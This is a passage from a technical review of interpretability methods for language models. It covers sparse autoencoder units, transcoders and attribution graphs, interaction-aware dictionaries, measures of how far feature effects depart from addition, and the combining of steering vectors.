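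This case was especially easy for combinations because two colours and two shapes make only four pairs. Ten colours and ten shapes would make 100 pairs from 20 features. The researchers expected SAEs to recover the single features once each pair became rare enough.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found combined features in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. They trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break down the 49,152 feature directions of an SAE for that model. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Across all the features, the parts accounted for about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown was incomplete.

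Features that each represent a combination make new combinations harder to predict. If a dictionary has features for "blue square" and "red triangle" but none for "blue" or "triangle", there is no obvious way to predict the effect of a blue triangle. Combined features can also hide interactions. If the model treats blue squares differently from other blue shapes, the difference appears as part of the effect of the single "blue square" feature.

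Features can also be too narrow. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), an SAE learns separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. If the model's behaviour depends on the general category, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests it may, no single feature will show the full effect.

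In feature absorption, the SAE learns a general feature, but that feature is inactive in some places where a more specific one is active. A "punctuation" feature might be inactive on commas because the "comma" feature's direction already includes the punctuation component. Removing the "punctuation" feature at a comma would then do nothing, as if commas cancelled its effect. Steering with both features would add the punctuation component twice.

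A smaller or sparser SAE does not necessarily help. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE with too few features, or too few active at a time, mixes correlated features together.

Some concepts also take more than one dimension to represent. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2's activations. Locating a day on the circle takes two coordinates, because most values of one coordinate fit two points. If an SAE treats the coordinates as separate features, the effect of each will depend on the other.

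With the correct units, we could avoid these surprises without knowing the later weights, though "blue" and "square" could still interact through a threshold or an attention head. Newer training methods are designed to produce better units. *C2R* (2026), for example, penalises an SAE for spreading one meaning across several features. But there may be no single correct set of units. Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contained both new information and recombinations of features from smaller ones, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

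## Choosing units that show their interactions

An SAE breaks an activation into features, but it has no weights that connect one feature to another. Researchers who want to predict what two features do together can either measure the connections between features on each prompt or choose different units whose connections they can calculate. The choice affects which interactions they can see.

### Circuits of SAE features

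The sparse feature circuits method of Marks and colleagues keeps the SAE features and maps how they influence one another on a particular task. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) argues against this kind of map because it relies on linear approximations, which may not hold for other inputs.

An early feature affects a later one through a layer's neurons, and each neuron's response depends on its other inputs too. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt might show that this feature activates some later feature, but it would not show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature stays inactive on some other prompt that contains a Polish surname.

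The circuits are also very large. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that explaining a behaviour this way takes thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections.

### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces a layer's neurons with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns to predict the neurons' output from their input, whereas an SAE learns to reproduce its own input. Each feature has an encoder direction e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the output.

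This gives a simple formula for how much an earlier feature i contributes to a later feature j at the same token:

contribution = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The strength fᵢ changes from prompt to prompt. The second factor measures how well the direction that i writes matches the direction that j reads, and it stays fixed after training. If the information travels between tokens, the formula must also include the share of attention.

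A feature is active only if the contributions to it add up to more than a threshold. Like the ReLU neuron in the earlier example, a feature C may therefore be active only when A and B are both present. A researcher with the weights can calculate this before running any prompt that contains both. Unlike most neurons, C may also have a meaning that a person can describe.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features without knowing which were which, and found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. They could sometimes tell what a feature represents from its weights alone. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the strongest direct connections included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested that it represents Polish surnames.

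Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the neuron outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the explanations. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders merged them into features in the first layer.

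With ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The shorter cross-layer explanation does not show this interaction, which is an omission if the original model works the same way.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph uses these weights to show how a model produced its output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues run the model and record its attention patterns and the scale used in each normalisation step. They then replace the neurons with transcoder features, add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original output, and hold the attention patterns and scales at their recorded values.

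After these changes, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds. Every direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so the researchers can calculate it with the formula above, extended to cover the fixed attention. The graph has a node for each active feature, input token, correction and likely output, and an arrow for each direct effect. The direct effects on a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

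The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of arrows. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. Researchers then prune the graph and group features that play the same role. Human experts still derive the final circuit in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), but *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate the grouping.

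Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, after the letter N. In the graph, features for the last three words fed features for their first letters, which led to the answer "DAG". Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened a later group of features that promotes words starting with "DA", so the graph was right to show both as inputs to that group. To predict what happens when one input is missing, a researcher would also have to check whether the other alone passes the threshold.

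Some interactions, such as those in addition, appear in the graph as features. Suppose a feature takes its input directly from the two numbers and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Swapping the second numbers gives 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The feature's total input is the same for both pairs of sums, so it must also be active for at least one of the new sums, even though neither equals 5. One step is therefore not enough to recognise exactly the sums that equal 5. The graphs show an intermediate step, with features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

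### What the graph leaves out

Fixing the attention patterns removes one of the main sources of interaction. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model completes it with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but does not show why the model attended to it. The model did so because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt", and an attention head matched the two occurrences of "Aunt". Gao and colleagues note that Kamath and colleagues later traced attention to pairs of query and key features. The results are usually still complicated, because many heads contribute.

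Ameisen and colleagues check the graphs by changing features in the original model and seeing whether later features respond as predicted. They keep the attention patterns fixed in these experiments too, so neither the graphs nor the experiments would show an interaction that works by redirecting attention.

The predictions also get considerably worse over later layers, particularly for the size of the effects. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions). The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation scales cause the growing errors.

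Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an outside test on GPT-2 Small, with 589,824 cross-layer features. Replacing the neurons with these features gave the same next token as the original model 59% of the time. The test used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it.

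The most influential transcoder feature for one of the answers favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 for a war that began in 1790. Yet the texts that activated it most strongly fitted a later date. Goodfire suggests the mismatch may arise because the calculation isolates one feature, whereas features interact in the full model. If so, the label "later year" describes the combined effect of several features better than the effect of this one alone.

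### Weights that hold across prompts

Predicting what a model will do with an untested combination of features requires connections that hold beyond one prompt. Transcoders seem to provide them, since the connection weight dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every prompt, but in practice these weights are hard to read because millions of features share the same space and their directions overlap. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

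Their main remedy is to multiply each weight by the average strength of the source feature, giving more weight to cases where the target is strongly active:

adjusted weight = (dᵢ · eⱼ) × average(fᵢ × fⱼ) ÷ average(fⱼ)

The adjustment changes a weight of 5 between two features that are never active together to 0. It changes a weight of 0.1 to 2 if the source feature has an average strength of 20 when the target feature is active. Many more of the game feature's connections made sense after this adjustment.

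However, the adjustment gives zero to any pair of features that was never active together in the sample, so it discards the weights needed to predict untested combinations. It misses suppression for the same reason. It also makes some tiny raw weights important merely because the features often occur together.

The other remedy is to study a narrow subject. In a small research model, 2,931 features were active on two-digit addition, and most of the connections between them were interpretable. But few other subjects have such a short list of possible inputs.

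### Adding products to the dictionary

PolySAE takes a different approach and puts interactions into the dictionary itself. To the usual sum of features, Koromilas adds terms for pairs and triples:

x ≈ b + sum of fᵢdᵢ + sum of fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ + sum of fᵢfⱼfₖdᵢⱼₖ

The direction dᵢⱼ belongs to a pair of features, such as "star" and "coffee" for Starbucks, and appears only when both are active. Without a separate Starbucks feature, an ordinary SAE could not distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention stars and coffee.

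A separate direction for every pair of features would be impractical. The 16,384 features used for GPT-2 Small make about 134 million pairs, which would need roughly 100 billion numbers. PolySAE instead builds all the pair directions from 64 shared ones, so it can represent only interactions that fit this shared structure, but it is only about 3% larger than an ordinary SAE.

The products change what an ablation measures. Suppose "star" and "coffee" each add 1 to the score for some word, their product adds 2, and the later layers are affine. The score is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either and 4 with both, so the interaction is 2. When both are present, removing "star" also removes the product, so the score falls from 4 to 1.

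Koromilas tested PolySAE on four language models with three types of SAE each. On classification tasks such as identifying a news story's topic, its single features scored about 8 percentage points higher on average in F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Reconstruction did not improve, and the error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons. PolySAE becomes an ordinary SAE when its products are set to zero, so the higher error presumably comes from training rather than a lack of capacity. The products seem to have made the single features cleaner without recovering much missing activity.

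Of about 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active features, only 292,361 (0.6%) had a non-negligible learned interaction. A language model rated 70,000 of these and judged that 12% clearly matched the combined meaning of the two features. So even when two features interacted noticeably, describing each one often did not explain their product.

Koromilas also steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts. For example, adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model name the Keystone pipeline. PolySAE outperformed an ordinary SAE on 21 of the 27. But the experiment added only the two single-feature directions and left out the product, so it is stronger evidence for the quality of the features than for the learned interactions.

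### How much of the correction was interaction

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) separates the two kinds of improvement more directly. The study applied an SAE with 50,000 features to activations from the middle of OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. A second network was then trained to predict the SAE's errors from its features. One part of this network added up the features with new weights, and the other multiplied features together so that it could represent interactions.

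The second network reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%. The linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction and the nonlinear part 4.5%. A linear combination of features is still a sum, which is what an SAE's decoder already computes, so most of the improvement did not come from interactions between features, although Claflin calls both parts "feature integration". Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn the linear part. The comparison also used only the SAE's 250 strongest features, so some of the linear correction may have compensated for the features left out.

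The nonlinear part made up 4.5% of the correction's size. If it also accounted for 4.5% of the error reduction, it removed only about 1% of the original error. This estimate is rough because a small correction can remove more or less error than its size suggests, but a test on the model's output gave a similar result. Claflin replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. The linear part reduced this change by 29.8% and the nonlinear part by 0.9%.

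Training the SAE and the added network together gave a larger improvement, with 41.3% less reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE. In this version, the linear part alone reduced the disturbance by 50.9%, and the nonlinear part (the products) alone reduced it by 8.6%. Both together reduced it by 51.9%, so adding the products to the linear part gained only one percentage point.

These results suggest that the activation at this layer is mostly a sum of features plus errors that a better sum could fix. Interactions could still account for more than a few per cent of behaviour, because most of them could arise in later layers.

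Claflin looked for one interaction in behaviour, using words that varied in formality and emotion. The effect of changing a learned combination feature depended on both properties at once (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence because, of 7,500 features, this one was the most sensitive to these same properties.

### Grouping features that occur together

Another option is to use larger units. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped SAE features across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their strengths had a correlation above 0.9 over the tokens of a prompt. They dropped features that were active on more than 1% of ordinary text, and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a module.

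Some modules corresponded to concepts, such as China, and others to relations, such as "capital city". The researchers asked the model for the capital of China, but switched off those two modules and amplified the ones for Nigeria and "language". The model answered "English".

This is a useful test of composition because the researchers changed concepts and relations both separately and together. If the two kinds of change failed independently, the success rate for both would be the product of the separate rates:

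| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed | Product of the separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

The separate results predict the combined result almost exactly for countries. They overestimate it for translation, which suggests that the modules interfere with each other there. The verb results are harder to interpret because averages hide large differences between tasks. Changing both worked 79% of the time when the new task was to give a word's first letter, but almost never when it was to give a synonym, antonym or past tense.

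Modules worked better than single features. On the country questions, changing only the most influential feature succeeded in 83% of cases for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both. But choosing the modules took some manual work, and their labels were unreliable. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain.

The modules group features by correlation rather than by interaction. Putting two features in one module leaves fewer combinations to test, but hides any interaction between them. Features that suppress each other will not end up in the same module.

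### Models built to be readable

The methods so far are for interpreting models that developers trained for other purposes. Developers can also train a model so that its interactions are easier to read.

A bilinear layer is a layer of gated neurons without the nonlinear function, so each neuron just multiplies two weighted sums. As Pearce and colleagues show, any output of the layer is then a sum over pairs of input features:

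output = sum over all i and j of fᵢ × fⱼ × qᵢⱼ

The numbers qᵢⱼ come directly from the weights and form a complete list of the pairwise interactions in that layer, including those between features that have never occurred together. A layer without constants has no interactions among three or more features. The list can be long, but the researchers found that a few patterns accounted for most of it in small image classifiers. In a small language model, they found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

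In the researchers' tests, bilinear layers performed as well as the gated layers in current models for the same training time, and slightly worse for the same amount of data. But the formula covers only one bilinear layer. Two in a row can multiply up to four features together, and the model also has attention and normalisation, which the formula doesn't cover. An existing model would also need retraining to use bilinear layers.

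Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead reduced the number of connections. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could without losing much accuracy. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

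One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another represents its type. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. The circuit diagram shows why the model needs both neurons.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list in Python code with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that extra opening brackets in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets. They also predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the signal, so that the model would close it with only one. Both predictions were correct. The researchers had found the weakness in a sparse model,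 but long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

These were simple tasks, and Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for close study because they looked easy. Each took about a day of work. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable ordinary models, and the researchers do not expect them to reach the level of the most capable models. The researchers also trained sparse models to match the activations of an existing ordinary model. Changing a feature in the sparse model could then change the ordinary model's behaviour as expected, but they tested this on only two tasks.

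A model with fewer connections can still have many that are hard to understand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed individual weights and had a language model describe when each one mattered. They counted a description only if it also worked on new text. Descriptions passed this test for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and about 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that passed.

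### Comparing the choices

For an existing model, transcoders are probably the best starting point, because their weights let researchers calculate some effects of a combination before running the model. The calculation is most reliable when the interaction comes from a threshold and least reliable when it depends on attention. PolySAE is more useful for finding meanings that exist only in combination, and modules are more useful for changing a whole concept at once. Developers who can train a new model have better options, at least for small models. They could also train crosscoders (dictionaries that can span several layers) to reduce the interactions between features.

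| Units | Interactions they show | Main cost | What they hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature circuits | Influences between SAE features on a given task | Very large circuits | Whether the influences hold for other inputs |
| Transcoders with an attribution graph | Features that feed the same later feature on one prompt | Training the transcoder, then hours of analysis | Changes in attention and normalisation; inactive features |
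| Transcoder weights across prompts | Possible connections between any two features | Separating real connections from overlap | Attention; suppression and new pairs, if filtered by co-occurrence |
| PolySAE | Pairs and triples that add something new to an activation | Training a new dictionary | What later layers do with the result |
| Co-activation modules | Effects of combining whole concepts and relations | Choosing modules by hand | Interactions inside a module; suppression |
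| Bilinear layers | Every pairwise interaction within a layer | Retraining the model | Interactions across layers and through attention |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Complete small circuits, including attention | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | How larger models handle complex tasks |

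## Measuring how far a group of features departs from addition

The two-by-two contrast measures the interaction between two features, but a single token can activate hundreds. Ma and colleagues developed a measure for larger groups. For each prompt, it gives the share of the variation in a model's behaviour that no sum of separate feature effects can explain.

### Running the experiment

The experiment needs a prompt and a number that measures the model's behaviour. If the prompt is a sentence that breaks off before its verb, the number can be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

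The researchers apply an SAE to the activation at one layer and token, and select the 16 strongest features. They independently keep each feature or subtract its contribution, with equal probability. They leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE does not reproduce, so keeping all 16 features gives exactly the original activation. They then run the later layers on the altered activation and record the score.

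Sixteen features have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible coalitions. The researchers sample 384 of them, set aside 128 for testing, and fit two models to the other 256. The additive model has 17 coefficients, one for each feature plus a constant. The pairwise model has another 120, one for each pair of features. Both fits minimise the average squared error.

This additive model averages each feature's effect over coalitions in which about half of the other features are missing, whereas ordinary ablation removes one feature at a time from an otherwise intact activation. With enough data, the model gives the most accurate sum possible for coalitions chosen by coin toss, so adding up separate ablation results cannot do better on average and may do much worse.

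### A worked example

Suppose there are only two features, A and B. The score is 0 with neither, 1 with either one and 4 with both.

| Features kept | Score | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B only | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The scores have a mean of 1.5 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 2.25. The best additive fit misses every score by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25. The SAE additivity residual (SAR) is the ratio of the two:

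SAR = 0.25 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 0.11

The additive model explains the other 89% of the variation. But the first three scores alone would give a prediction of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for both features together, half the true score. The additive fit gives 3.5, which is much closer, because it also uses the score with both features. A low SAR therefore does not guarantee that single-feature tests will predict a combination well.

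Another way to get the same result is to write the scores as a formula. Let a be +1 when A is present and −1 when it is absent, and define b in the same way for B. Then

g = 1.5 + a + b + 0.5ab

gives all four scores exactly. This is a Walsh decomposition, a kind of Fourier analysis for on-off variables. Across the four coalitions, a, b and ab are uncorrelated, so the squares of their coefficients add up to the variance: 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. The interaction term supplies 0.25 of that.

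With more features, the formula has a term for every possible group. The coefficient for a group of k features is its average interaction over all backgrounds, divided by 2ᵏ. For the pair in the example, that is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. This allows researchers to split the variation by order:

SARᵣ = (sum of squared coefficients for groups of more than r features) ÷ variance

SAR₁ is the share that the best additive model misses, and SAR₂ is the share that the best model still misses when it also has terms for pairs. With 16 features, SAR₁₆ is always zero, because a formula with a term for every group fits every score. In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate SAR from prediction errors on the 128 test coalitions, so their figures also include some error from fitting the models to limited data.

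### Removing features that are already active

The main experiments tested three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) on six behaviours: repeating a name, choosing a verb form, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, comparing two numbers, and working out who received something in sentences like the one about Mary and John. This gave 18 settings, with 1,000 prompts in each.

The median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so for a typical prompt the additive model explained about 92% to 98.5% of the variation. In all three models, recalling facts was less additive than repeating names or choosing verbs.

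These figures come from fairly late layers. For factual recall in Mistral, SAR₁ was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.06 at layer 24. In eight of nine comparisons, it was lower at the latest layer tested than at the earliest, probably in part because fewer nonlinear steps remained after the later layer. The exception was repeating names in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

Adding pairs raised rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores of the test coalitions, in all 18 settings. The average rose from 0.978 to 0.996. There was little room for improvement because the additive model already ranked most coalitions correctly, as it does in the worked example. The gain is clearer when each model is used to pick the test coalition with the highest score. On average, the additive model's pick fell short of the best by 2.7% of the range of scores, and the pairwise model's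 by 0.5%.

A model with 120 extra coefficients might do better just because it is more flexible. To test this, the researchers replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples. The models with triples ranked coalitions less accurately than the models with pairs in every setting. In most settings, pairs accounted for more than 60% of what the additive model missed, but for comparing numbers in Gemma the figure was only 28%.

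Pairwise models need enough data. With 160 coalitions for fitting instead of 256, adding pairs improved the ranking in only 9 of the 18 settings. The rankings were more reliable than the residuals. When the researchers drew new random coalitions for the same prompts, SAR₁ typically varied by about 14% and rank fidelity by less than 0.4%.

### Comparing SAE features with random mixtures

A low SAR does not by itself show that SAE features are good units. If the later layers respond almost linearly to small changes in the activation, any 16 directions will have nearly additive effects.

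To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them, which rotates the axes within the same part of the activation space. The mixtures have the same sum as the original contributions, so keeping all of them gives the original activation. But removing one mixture changes many features slightly instead of removing one feature completely.

The SAE features had a lower median SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 settings, but the size of the difference varied a lot:

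| Setting | SAE features | Random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a verb form, Mistral | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Comparing numbers, Llama | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Mary-and-John sentences, Gemma | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Comparing numbers, Mistral | 0.065 | 0.066 |

This is good evidence that the choice of units matters. But even with random mixtures, the additive model explained at least 82% of the variation for a typical prompt, so much of the additivity does not depend on finding meaningful features. Random mixtures are also a fairly weak baseline for an SAE.

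### Adding sixteen steering directions

Steering gave very different results. Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B with 16 features published in *CorrSteer* (2025), each from a different layer between 12 and 30, and kept the published strengths. The CorrSteer method finds SAE features whose activity during an answer correlates with whether the answer is correct, then tests whether amplifying them helps.

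A coalition was now a set of directions to add. The researchers sampled 1,024 of the 65,536 possible coalitions and scored each one by the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers 14 subject areas. They used half of the sampled coalitions for fitting and half for testing.

| Model of the combined effect | Share of variation unexplained | Rank fidelity |
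|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Pairwise | 0.389 | 0.779 |

The additive model explained only about 36% of the variation in accuracy, and adding pairwise terms raised this to 61%. The pairwise terms increased rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry but reduced it from 0.51 to 0.42 for law, and they made the ranking worse in 4 of the 14 subjects. Each subject had only 100 questions, so the pairwise model may have fitted noise in some subjects.

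### Why steering was less additive

The steering experiment differed from the removal experiments in several ways, including the number of layers that followed the intervention. A direction added at layer 12 passes through the thresholds, attention heads and normalisation steps of nearly 20 more layers, and the other directions change the activations that those steps work on. But depth alone probably does not explain the difference in SAR₁. Removing features at layer 8 of Llama gave an SAR₁ between 0.20 and 0.32 on the four behaviours tested there, well below 0.64.

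Another possible cause is how far the changes move the activation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' formula implies that larger changes tend to interact more. Consistent with this, subtracting only half of each contribution lowered SAR₁ in eight of the nine settings where Ma and colleagues tried it. Also, removal only takes away what the prompt activated, while steering can add features that the prompt would never activate.

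However, the steering may have been quite weak. The directions' strengths ranged from 0.34 to 1.12, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average activation length of about 35 at layer 19 of the chat version of the same model. If the directions had a length of 1, each would have changed the activation by about 1% to 3% of its length.

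The measure of behaviour may matter more. The removal experiments used the model's raw scores for words, which can change gradually, but accuracy changes only when a different answer gets the highest score. Suppose the correct answer scores 1 point below the top answer, and each of two directions adds 0.6 to the correct answer's score. Neither direction alone changes the model's answer, but both together do, so the effects on accuracy are not additive even though the effects on the score are. If the directions are small, they will mostly affect questions on which two answers are nearly tied, where this problem is greatest.

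The experiment does not separate these causes. Scoring the same combinations by how far the correct answer leads the alternatives would show how much of the residual comes from using accuracy.

SAR₁ also depends on the number of directions. In a smaller version of the experiment, it was 0.26 with 6 directions and 0.78 with 16. The effect was much smaller when active features were removed. On the number-comparison task in Gemma-3 1B, SAR₁ rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20.

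### Other studies of steering with several vectors

Most research on combined steering tests whether each intended effect is still visible when the vectors act together, not whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. Two vectors can count as a success even if each loses a third of its effect, and effects that add exactly can still cancel each other.

In *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for "concise" and "expert" partly cancel. At layer 14 of the model studied, they had a cosine similarity of −0.45, where 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, adding these two gives a push of only 0.55 in each intended direction. The vectors for "casual" and "empathetic" had a similarity of 0.46, so adding them gives a push of 1.46. Anyone who knows the directions can calculate both results in advance. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that the side effects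 of overlapping personality vectors remain predictable when researchers combine them.

Removing the overlap does not always help. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that forcing all the personality directions to be at right angles made steering much less effective, so its method separates only pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that adding vectors can work. It combines a vector for answering in another language with one for brevity, in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It adds each vector at the layer and strength that worked best for it alone. For example, Llama-3.1 8B answered an English question about vaccination with a very short reply in German. The combination was less reliable at later layers, where the two vectors overlapped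 more.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, had less success combining vectors for writing styles such as rhetorical questions, similes and a formal tone. They combined two vectors in several ways on two models, and the average style score fell by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale compared with using one vector at a time. When they added the vectors to Qwen2.5-7B at different layers, the score fell by 27 points and the text was often incoherent. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the requested styles at all.

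Dilution may explain part of this decline. Some of the methods average the vectors, so each of four vectors gets only a quarter of the total strength. The methods that rescale every vector to the same length before averaging produced more coherent text as the number of styles grew, as weaker steering would. Dilution does not explain why vectors at separate layers failed, since each kept its full strength. Kang and colleagues may have had better results because language and length are easier to vary independently than two writing styles. They also chose from a wider range of layers.

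A difference in strength can also look like an interaction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three features in Qwen3-1.7B, labeled philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder at the cosmos. Adding 500 units of each put philosophical words into 32 of 36 practical texts, such as recipes, while adding 500 units of the philosophy feature alone did so in none of 45. But the three directions together made a change almost twice as long as the philosophy direction alone. When the philosophy feature alone was raised to 1,000 units, philosophical words appeared in 25 of 45 texts, so much of the apparent interaction came from the size of the change.

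Subtracting the same features gave stronger evidence of an interaction. When the researchers subtracted 500 units of all three, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes where the content should have been. They then compared changes of about the same size:

| Change to the activation | Texts with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| Subtracting all three features | 7 of 72 |
| Subtracting twice as much of the philosophy feature | 1 of 90 |
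| Adding or subtracting a random direction | 6 of 2,400 |
| Subtracting three unrelated features (five sets) | 0 of 360 |

The unrelated features also damaged the text, but differently. So the effect depends on which features the researchers combine, even though these three directions are nearly at right angles. It is less clear whether the effect needs all three. Subtracting any two left most recipes readable, but these changes were about 20% smaller because the researchers did not increase the strength to compensate.

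Another approach is to extract a vector for the combination itself and test whether it is a sum of the single vectors. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 pairs of personality tendencies in three small models. They extracted each joint direction by comparing a model's activations as it played characters who scored high or low on both tendencies, then fitted that direction as a weighted sum of the two single directions. With the joint direction scaled to length 1, the remainder averaged 0.38 in length in Llama, 0.35 in Qwen and 0.19 in Gemma. With joint directions for unrelated tendencies, the remainders were about twice as long.

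In Llama, the single directions therefore account for roughly 85% of the joint direction's squared length. The remaining 15% or so may not reflect a real interaction, because each direction came from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters, and other characters would have given a somewhat different direction. The researchers also did not test whether the weighted sum changes behaviour the same way as the joint direction.

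Other researchers try to correct for interactions instead of predicting them. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) jointly trains gates that adjust each vector's strength to the context. This preserved more of the model's general knowledge than adding the vectors at constant strength. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) replaces addition with a nonlinear method, but leaves open when and why that works better. By contrast, *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives vectors from changes to a model's weights and reports that they combine accurately by addition.

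Using more features for one purpose can also cause side effects. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) steered the sentiment of text from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. Using 50 features instead of 20 strengthened the effect on sentiment, but in one model it raised a measure of formality from 57.7% without steering to 94.5%.

### Shapley values and other ways to average

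The Walsh coefficients give every coalition of features equal weight. A pair's coefficient times four is its Banzhaf interaction index, a measure from game theory that treats features as players and the score as what a coalition of players wins. The better-known Shapley interaction index instead gives equal weight to each size of background, the set of other features present.

The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices can differ greatly. With 16 features, a pair has 14 others in the background and 16,384 possible backgrounds. Suppose the pair has an interaction of 3 when all 14 others are present and 0 otherwise. The Banzhaf index is 3 ÷ 16,384, or about 0.0002. The Shapley index is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2, because it gives equal weight to each of the 15 possible background sizes, from 0 to 14. Someone who plans to remove only these two features from an intact activation needs the value 3, which neither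 index gives.

Other variants, such as Faith-Shapley and Shapley–Taylor, summarise behaviour using only groups up to a chosen size. *SPEX* (2025) gives formulas for calculating all of these indices from Fourier coefficients, so researchers who have the full decomposition do not need new experiments for each index.

Ma and colleagues keep the equal weights because Shapley weights would make the presence of one feature depend on the presence of others, and the variance would then no longer split neatly into orders. They also point out that the indices for single features and pairs cannot measure how much larger groups contribute. That takes additional runs, such as the test coalitions.

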